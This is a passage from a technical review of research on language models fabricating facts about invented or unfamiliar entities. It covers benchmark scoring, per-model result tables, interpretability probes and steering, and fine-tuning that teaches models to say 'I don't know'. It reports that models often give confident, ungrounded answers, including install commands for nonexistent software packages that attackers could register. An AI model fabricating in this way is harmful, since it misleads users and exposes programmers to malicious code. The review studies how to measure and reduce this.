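For Model A this is 600/1,000 and for Model B it is 480/800, so both score 60%, although one makes far more errors. The F-score also rewards guessing. Answering one more question raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model at 60% gains by guessing even when it is only 31% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out this loophole, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

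Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and the share of questions about invented things. On the questions about real things alone, B scores higher than A once the penalty exceeds about 0.43 points. If fabrications about invented things carry the same penalty and we count all 1,000 questions, B scores higher from about 0.10 points. At a penalty of 0.2, B scores higher when half of the questions are about invented things, but A does when only a tenth are.

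In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask models for three facts about a real person, work or place. They give one point for each correct fact and one point for an abstention, so answering scores higher than abstaining only if a model gets more than one of the three facts right on average.

Users might weigh hallucinations against refusals differently. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. The participants found refusals the least satisfying, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. This suggests that many people would prefer Model A. However, the questions all had real answers, and people may feel differently about a refusal if it explains that the thing they asked about doesn't exist.

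### Results by model

Bang and colleagues tested 13 assistants, most of them released in 2024. The first three columns of figures give results on PreciseWikiQA, and the last two give false acceptance rates for invented things.

| Model | Declined real questions | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all real questions | Accepted mixed names | Accepted generated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 20% | 7% |
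| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 95% | 78% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 76% | 24% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 76% | 19% | 59% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19% | 68% | 26% | 61% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 13% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16% | 78% | 18% | 48% | 11% |
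| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 18% | 69% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 66% | 19% |

Llama 3.1 405B has the lowest error rate when it answers and the lowest false acceptance rates, but it declined 56.77% of the real questions. It answered 32% of the real questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, while GPT-4o was right on 53% and wrong on 43%. GPT-4o scores higher on these questions unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one, in which case Llama does.

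The table doesn't show how many of Llama's refusals lost a correct answer, but comparing two models of the same size gives a rough indication. Out of every hundred questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32 more than Llama 3.1 70B, getting about 10 more right and 22 more wrong. If the two models learned much the same facts, the older one could have correctly answered fewer than a third of the extra questions it refused. The newer model also accepted far more invented things as real.

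The refusal rate also depends heavily on what testers ask for. When another part of *HalluLens* asked for a paragraph about a real subject instead of a single fact, Llama 3.1 405B declined only 9% of the time. These subjects came from the better-known half of the pages, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, paragraph requests are a fairer comparison for the questions about invented things, which also ask for descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B declined 23% of paragraph requests about real subjects, so it distinguishes real things from invented ones much better than its 83% refusal rate on short questions suggests.

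Every model accepted mixed names more often than generated ones, sometimes by a wide margin. This is plausibly because a mixed name contains something real. A model that has learned about a genus, for example, can describe its typical members whatever the second word of the name is. Acceptance also varied with the kind of thing named. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 97% of the invented bacteria but 28% of the invented medicines. Gemma 2 27B refuses to discuss medicines, and leaving them out raises its false acceptance rate from 61% to 81%. Because the rate depends on which invented names a test uses as well as on the model, comparing rates from different tests is risky.

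### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers often use packages, which are bundles of code published under a name. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish code there for people to install. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 models with openly available weights on 270 programming requests that cannot be satisfied. They also wrote 91 controls, in which a small edit to the request makes the task possible.

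Across all the models, 54% of the replies to the impossible requests were ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something that doesn't exist or is presented as doing something it can't. Another 31% were refusals, and the remaining 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelt package name. Two-thirds of the ungrounded replies contained no caveat, and another 19% mentioned a possible problem but still included the code. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests.

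Many of the 270 requests ask for something that a theorem rules out, rather than for an invented thing. One example is counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The rate of ungrounded code on these requests fell from 84% among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% among those with at least 80 billion. For invented packages, features and the like, it fell only from 88% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated answers to all 22 requests that named an invented JavaScript or Rust package. When asked about one called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip.

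The difference makes sense because a model can learn a theorem from many texts and apply it to new cases, but it cannot infer from a general principle whether someone has published a package under a particular name. It has to rely on how familiar the name is, and dotenv-vault-lite looks much like the names of real packages. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against the public registries instead of waiting for larger models.

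MiniMax-M3, the best model in the study, wrote ungrounded code for 23% of the impossible requests and refused none of the controls. This is weak evidence against the trade-off in *HalluLens*, because the controls were easy. 95% of the replies to them were correct, so even a cautious model had little reason to decline. PreciseWikiQA, by contrast, includes many obscure facts that a model may well not know. To measure how often caution makes models refuse programming tasks they could do, testers would need controls that use obscure real packages.

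### What can distort the results

An invented name may turn out to belong to something real. In the code study, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists but does something quite different. The mixed species names in *HalluLens* carry a similar risk. The database behind them holds about 145,000 records, but biologists have named well over a million species, so a name missing from it could still be real. A few such cases would hardly change the averages, but they would penalise the models that had learned the most biology.

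The opposite problem is a name that sounds made up. "Sruseoc", from UnknownBench, looks unlike any ordinary English word, so a model could decline to describe it yet miss a more realistic invention. Dasu and colleagues found that models accepted a misspelt version of a real software package name 14% of the time, but fabricated on 94% of the requests that named a well-formed, invented JavaScript package. So a low false acceptance rate on odd-looking names is weak evidence of how a model handles names like Storyhouse.

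Judges also differ, above all on replies that question whether something exists. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade the same replies ten times to find those on which its verdicts varied most. One was about the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán. The model said it couldn't find such a player and suggested that the name might be slightly different. This would be an ideal reply about an invented footballer, but Guzmán is real, and the judge's verdicts varied on whether the model had attempted an answer.

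Even the written rules differ on incomplete answers. Under the original SimpleQA rules, a reply that gives only part of the answer and contradicts none of it counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing text in a model's parameters, uses a version of the test that counts such a reply as incorrect. A model that gives only the correct year when asked for a full date would therefore be marked wrong in *Cortex*, but would look cautious under the original rules.

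Some differences between models may be smaller than the judge's error rate. The *HalluLens* judge disagreed with people on about 5% of replies, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 2% of the generated names. We can be confident that this model fabricates far less than Mistral 7B, but the exact figure is unreliable. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded its own replies and those of other Llama models. People checked a sample of its verdicts, which offers some protection against bias towards these models.

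Test questions can leak into training text. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, and a model that has trained on its answers will score well without recalling more facts in general. Published lists of invented names have the same weakness, because a model can learn to decline questions about exactly those names. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, and their results still varied by only about a percentage point between runs. Robertson and colleagues also generate new questions, using a database of linked facts. New names don't fully solve the problem, since a developer can use the published method to make thousands of similar names and train a model to decline questions about them. Only names built differently would show whether the model had learned anything more general.

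The wording of a question can make a model more or less likely to fabricate. In one UnknownBench template, a concept is described as something that "is not very widely known", and the model is asked to explain it in layman's terms. This gives an innocent reason for the model not to recognize the word, and probably encourages fabrication. Liu and colleagues also told models to answer in a single sentence, which leaves little room to express doubt. In the code study, requests framed as internal documentation produced ungrounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those in which the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one of these framings, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap. Warning a model that some of the things may not exist would presumably reduce fabrication, and would make the model look more careful than it is when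 users give no warning.

Finally, these tests grade a single reply to a single question. In ordinary use, someone told that Storyhouse doesn't seem to exist may insist that they were there last week. A model that declined at first could then give in and describe the shop, and the false acceptance rate would not include that failure.

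## Studies of what happens inside the model

Test scores measure how often a model fabricates, but not whether it internally distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones. A model that can't make this distinction can fabricate less only by declining more questions of every kind. Researchers have looked for signs of the distinction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

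### Reading and changing the numbers

A language model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. For each piece, every layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The hidden state at the last piece of a name can carry information about the whole name. The model computes the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the end of the question.

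A linear probe checks whether a hidden state contains a particular kind of information. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for one group of examples, such as questions the model goes on to decline, and low for another. If the probe also sorts new examples correctly, the hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

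A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason. Kazei trained one to detect questions about events that happened after the model's training text ended, and it was right 98% of the time. But a simple program given only the words of the question was right about 95% of the time, mostly because such questions name a recent year.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The one Kazei used has a dictionary of 32,768 directions and uses 50 of them for each hidden state. Researchers call these directions features, and label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active. The label is an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to other things.

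Steering tests whether a direction affects the reply. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state,

new state = old state + α × direction,

and see what the model writes. A large enough push in any direction can derail a model, so a careful experiment also tries random directions of the same size. Steering can show that a direction is a lever on the behaviour of a particular model. It can't show how often the lever is in the wrong position in ordinary use, because the researchers moved it themselves.

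### Features that mark a name as recognised

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

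They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones, for example, would score 0.85 as a marker of unknown entities. They kept the features whose lowest score across the different kinds of entity was highest, so a feature that worked only for cities would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers.

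In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Since the last two titles consist of ordinary words, the "unknown" feature must respond to more than rare spellings.

These examples are invented, but most of the entities labelled unknown were real ones the model knew little about. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to a systematic test of entities absent from the training text by using 283 songs released after that text ended. The "unknown" features were more active on these songs and the "known" features less active, although a few of the titles may still have appeared in training.

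All these features came from the base model, before any training as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Steering it along the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of entity, and made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers altered the model so that no layer could write along that direction.

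Steering along the "known" direction had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one case, though, the steered model made up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before. Both effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

It seems that assistant training connected refusals to a signal the base model already had. This is encouraging because linking an existing signal to a reply should be easier than creating one. But the steering pushes were about twice as large as the hidden state, far beyond anything that occurs in normal use. In one example, larger pushes caused errors. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With a moderate push it declined to answer, with a larger one it called him a professional soccer player, and with the largest its reply began with a stray fragment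 of a word.

The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. When asked about a known player, the model first gathers information at the last token of the name, and later layers copy the relevant fact to the position where the answer begins. Steering along the "unknown" direction made those later layers draw less on the name, even when the player was famous. When steering makes the model refuse, it may therefore be blocking retrieval of the fact as well as strengthening the tendency to decline.

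### A default that a familiar name can switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced some of its internal parts. This let them map which features strengthened or weakened which others for a single prompt.

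Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku with Michael Batkin, a name the model has no facts about. When the prompt is an unfinished sentence about him ending in "plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "pickleball". When a user asks in a conversation which sport he plays, Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him.

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. They are on by default, whatever the question.
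2. The pieces of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unfamiliar name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The mention of sport activates other features that favour naming a sport. The "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply starts with an apology.
4. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

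Steering mostly supported this account. When the "known answer" features were forced on, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When the same features were suppressed, it sometimes answered the question about Jordan with a word like "Underspecified".

This arrangement can fail when a familiar name switches off the default but the model can't recall the fact that the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of the research team. The "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

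An invented name could cause the same error if part of it is familiar. This would fit with how often models accepted mixed species names in *HalluLens*, since a real genus name might activate the "known" features as Karpathy's name did. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace any species names, so this is a guess.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, forcing the "unfamiliar name" features on was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, which suggests that the map leaves out other parts of the mechanism. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from those successes. We can conclude that Haiku sometimes fabricates in this way, but we don't know what share of its fabrications arise this way.

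### Some models answer by default

Kazei found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, which declined 147 of 784 factual questions and answered 402 wrongly. All 147 refusals were on questions meant to be about events after its training text ended. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, though it answered 156 of them wrongly. The refusals nearly always opened by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff, so a recent date, rather than an unfamiliar subject, seems to prompt them.

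A probe could still tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and it was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best program that used only the question. The advantage was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state once, just before the first word of the reply, on 30 questions of each kind. The first column of the table gives the size of the push relative to the hidden state. Negative numbers are pushes away from refusal.

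| Push | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Correct answers that stay correct | Refusals that stay refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 93% | 17% |
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% | 100% |

Pushing Qwen's hidden state strongly along this direction made nearly every reply open like a refusal, but fewer than a third of the wrong answers became actual refusals. In the rest, the model still answered, for instance by writing "As of 2024" and then stating a false fact. Kazei got about the same result by making replies start with refusal words, without editing the hidden state. The direction therefore controls how Qwen's replies open, but has little further effect on whether it fabricates.

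Pushing Qwen in the other direction turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, so it had not been refusing many questions that it could have answered correctly.

Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of its wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions, and a far larger push reached 87%. Ferrando and colleagues got almost 100% with the same model, but they pushed at several points in the prompt and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which could miss an invention later in the reply. The two experiments also used different questions, so the gap may have other causes. Still, the higher figure is best read as the most a strong push can achieve.

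Kazei also searched the whole dictionary for a feature that marks confabulation and found none. The features most typical of wrong answers tracked the topic, the phrasing or the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact. Haiku, by contrast, declines by default. Llama 3.2 3B looks more like Haiku, since it declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not get right. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, though the models also differ in other ways.

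The failed search is fairly weak evidence that no such feature exists. The dictionary came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. None of the questions was written to ask about invented entities, and an automated check flagged 22 of the 400 least-checked questions for a wrong reference answer or a false premise.

How often a model declines to answer by default matters for reinforcement learning, which needs some abstentions to reinforce. On PopQA, a set of questions graded by the popularity of their subjects, Llama 3.2 3B declined 63% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B less than 2%, so such training would have very few abstentions to reinforce in Qwen.

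### Errors that look like recall

A sign that a model is unfamiliar with a subject does not help detect its mistakes about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. If it says that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably learned nothing about her.

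Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, each containing a name. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. A change larger than the average for correct answers meant the model had relied heavily on the name, and they called these errors associated. They called the rest unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

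The mix of answers depends on how well known the subject is. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%.

The researchers then tested how well a probe could tell errors from correct answers. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best probe on Llama scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. The hidden state evidently reflects whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, which is not the same as whether the answer is true.

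Some of this follows from the definitions, since Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors for their dependence on the name. But they also corrupted the hidden states directly, both at the name and at the end of the sentence, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers, which the sorting test did not guarantee.

Hidden states also carry more information about correctness in some models than in others. On PopQA, Kazei's probe for correct answers scored 25 points higher than a program given only the question in Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 points higher in Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage was only about 6 points in Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model.

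Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to refuse. They used 1,000 unassociated errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the trained model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. For familiar subjects, then, it refused about as often when its earlier answer had been right as when it had been wrong. When they trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions that had produced errors of that kind.

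If these rates held across all the questions, training on unassociated errors would remove about 6,400 errors and lose about 1,000 correct answers, or roughly six errors removed for each correct answer lost. For the most popular subjects, where Llama was right 52% of the time, the ratio would be about two to one. The trade-off is therefore much better on a test full of obscure names than it would be for people who ask mostly about famous ones.

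Most invented entities should fall on the easier side of this divide, because a model can't have learned facts about them. That would explain why a model can get much better at declining to answer questions about them while still making confident mistakes about real people. Invented names with a familiar part are likely exceptions, because the familiar part could bring up associations as Obama's name does. Cheang and colleagues did not test either kind of invented name.

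### Asking outright whether something exists

Researchers can also test recognition by asking the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B whether each of a list of things was real or fictional. They wrote the start of the answer, "It is", and compared the probabilities the model gave to the next word:

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

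They averaged this over three wordings of the question and three sets of background instructions, with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The average was 0.008 for 24 invented entities and 0.946 for 24 real ones. Mistaking one real entity for fiction would account for roughly the whole shortfall from 1.

Each invented entity had a real partner of the same type. For example, the invented mineral orrenite was paired with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. One invented bird, *Lophura brennae*, shares its genus with its real partner, *Lophura nycthemera*. The 24 invented names averaged 0.008, so none can have scored above about 0.2, and the model therefore rejected *Lophura brennae* too. In *HalluLens*, an earlier and slightly smaller Qwen model accepted 64% of mixed names when asked to describe what they referred to.

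The comparison may overstate how well the model tells real names from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger matched the pairs by type but give no other rule for choosing the names. Many of the invented names, such as the Zarethian Accord and the element vantalium, sound like fantasy, and many of the real ones are famous. A model that labelled every unfamiliar name fictional would do almost as well. Adding obscure real entities to the test would show whether the model can do more than that, as would letting it answer that it doesn't know.

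In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who devised this kind of question, found a similar ability in larger models. The gap between real and made-up things in the models' answers was 87 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 78 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also trained linear probes to recognise true statements on other subjects and applied them to statements that these things exist. Asking the models worked far better than using the probes, which found gaps of only 30 and 29 points. On Qwen3-14B, the probe gave made-up things a 45% chance of being real. The hidden states must contain more than the probe picked up, since the model computed its own answers from them.

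Training can also damage this ability. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that presented one false fact as true. The average p(real) of the invented entities rose from 0.008 to 0.343, although the documents were about something else. Nutter and colleagues saw similar drift and reduced it by training the base model on such documents, then adding the resulting changes to the assistant.

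Sutradhar and Roger did not ask Qwen3-8B to describe the invented things, so we don't know how often it would have made up details about them. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that it might do so fairly often, since the models they tested accepted invented things as real about twice as often when the question was worded as if they existed.

The wording of the question probably explains some of this. A model asked "Real or fictional?" can reject the name by answering "fictional", but a model asked when the Merrowgate Library opened is expected to give a year, and has to depart from that form to say that there seems to be no such library.

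People rarely ask for the opening date of a library that doesn't exist, so a model could sensibly infer from the question that an unfamiliar library is real but obscure. This might excuse accepting that the library exists, but not making up the year. To avoid making it up, the model has to detect that it lacks the fact, and small models can be poor at this even when asked. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew entities about which it had got every fact wrong, it leaned towards "yes".

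A model may compute that a name is unfamiliar, but this signal may have little effect on an ordinary reply. It might be strong enough to decide between "real" and "fictional" but too weak to outweigh the features that favour giving a year. In a model like Qwen3-1.7B, where refusals seem to depend on dates, the signal might hardly affect refusals.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model a list of invented and obscure real names, and asking both whether each is fictional and for facts about it. If the model labelled an invented library fictional but still gave its opening year, training would need to make its ordinary replies match its labels, which should remove few correct answers. If it labelled obscure real libraries fictional too, the same training would also make it decline questions it could have answered.

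## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning

If a base model can already detect that a name is unfamiliar, fine-tuning on example answers could teach it either to decline or to answer anyway. Schulman and Goldberg argued that such training often teaches the model to answer, because the examples contain facts it has not learned. Researchers have since tested this by fine-tuning models on both learned and unlearned facts, and by replacing the answers a model had not learned with "I don't know".

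### Training on facts the model has not learned

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an early test on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it each of a set of questions about simple facts, such as where a place is, ten times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more drawn with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of facts) and as highly known if the most probable answer was right every time (24%). They put the rest into two grades in between.

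They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, all paired with correct answers, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. With 50 passes the model learned them too, and its accuracy on new questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

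accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now gets right, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown facts, learning all of them costs about four percentage points.

Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% after 50 passes, whereas it stayed at 98% after training on highly known facts alone. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, so learning where one place is could make the model answer wrongly about who founded something else. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis, as Schulman predicted.

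The design can't confirm that, because the model had no option to decline. A new wrong answer could mean either that the model had become more likely to guess or that it had lost the fact.

### Lost facts or a habit of guessing

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found good evidence that a model can lose facts it already knows when it is fine-tuned on new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other facts it had always got right. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when the unknown facts were left out.

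They next trained the model on examples that each assigned an invented place to a real country. In one set, the places were cities with names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both sets train the model equally to answer without knowledge, so if a habit of guessing caused the errors, both should do similar harm. With a million examples, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most four. With 10,000 examples, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more city-like.

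Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored under similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards answering "Greece" for Milan. They largely prevented this by penalising the model when its answers drifted from those of an earlier copy, which cut the loss from about 15 points to 2.

This explains the errors on known facts better than guessing does. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model had always answered correctly, and a readiness to guess about unfamiliar names would hardly affect those answers. So their result doesn't show whether imitation makes a model more likely to describe a shop like Storyhouse.

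### Unfamiliar questions get the answers used for unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this behaviour more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers tend to look like. It should then give the same sort of answer to new unfamiliar questions.

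The first experiment trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions and split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. After training, the model favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C.

They then trained three copies on open trivia questions, having measured familiarity by how many of 12 sampled answers the base model got wrong.

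| Answers in the training set | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, placed at random | About the same rate of "I don't know" at every level |

The last copy, a control, trained on as many refusals as the second but learned only how often to decline. To learn when to decline, the model needed refusals that matched the gaps in its own knowledge.

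If this account is right, a model asked about an invented shop will respond as it was trained to respond about real shops it had not learned about. Kang and colleagues tested only questions about real things, so applying the account to invented names is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

### Writing "I don't know" as the answer

The usual method of teaching refusals follows directly:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set, once or several times.
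2. Compare its answers with the reference answers, and mark the questions it gets wrong.
3. Replace the reference answer to each marked question with "I don't know" or something similar. Leave the other answers alone.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) replaced some answers with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty when training LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their main version instead kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so that training still used every fact. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing answers, on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model.

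Both groups report that the trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered. Multiplying that accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all questions answered correctly, shown below. The *R-Tuning* rows are for the replacement version of the 13-billion-parameter model, on a set of simple facts such as a person's citizenship.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
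|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Ordinary | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| | With refusals | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| *R-Tuning*, same subjects as training | Ordinary | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| | With refusals | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| *R-Tuning*, new subjects | Ordinary | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| | With refusals | 23% | 7% | 70% |

In Gekhman and colleagues' test, refusal training removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. In *R-Tuning*, it removed one wrong answer for each right answer lost on familiar subjects and nearly three on new ones. The same method can therefore have very different tradeoffs, which accuracy on answered questions alone doesn't show.

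Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on UnknownBench's questions about invented things, and the replacement versions declined more than 99% of them. This result doesn't show whether the models recognised the invented names, because the researchers left out the benchmark's matching questions about real things, and some of the models declined almost everything on other tests too. The smallest one answered only 2.4% of a set of exam questions on new subjects.

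The same test gives mixed evidence on whether ordinary fine-tuning causes fabrication about invented things. The three base models declined 7%, 2% and 5% of the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, they declined 1%, 21% and 2%, even though the prompt told them they could decline. Base models already fabricate so often that fine-tuning can't make them much worse, and its main fault may be that it doesn't stop them from fabricating.

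Meta used a form of this method in a large commercial model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a factuality stage that starts from passages of the model's training text. Llama 3 writes a question about a passage, answers it several times, and then checks its answers against the passage. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training answer. Meta's stated aim was to train the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add new facts. This stage may help explain why the Llama 3.1 models declined so many questions in *HalluLens*, but those models also went through preference training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

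### Rewriting long answers claim by claim

Ordinary instruction data consists mostly of long answers that mix facts a model has learned with facts it has not. Replacing a whole answer with "I don't know" would also remove the facts it has learned. Kang and colleagues noted that writing custom answers without the unfamiliar details could be expensive.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) automated the job in *Stick to What You Know* with a method they call Recall Rewrite. They applied it to 3,467 English questions and answers written by volunteers for an open dataset, then trained the base version of Qwen 3 4B on the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did everything except answer the test questions, at a cost of about $44.

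1. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into single claims, and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions draw an answer that supports it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

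About a fifth of the claims that needed knowledge were unknown to the base model, and 302 answers became refusals. Some true facts were removed because the base model could not recall them. One original answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. Another answer correctly identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but it became a refusal because the base model attributed the lyric to U2 all ten times.

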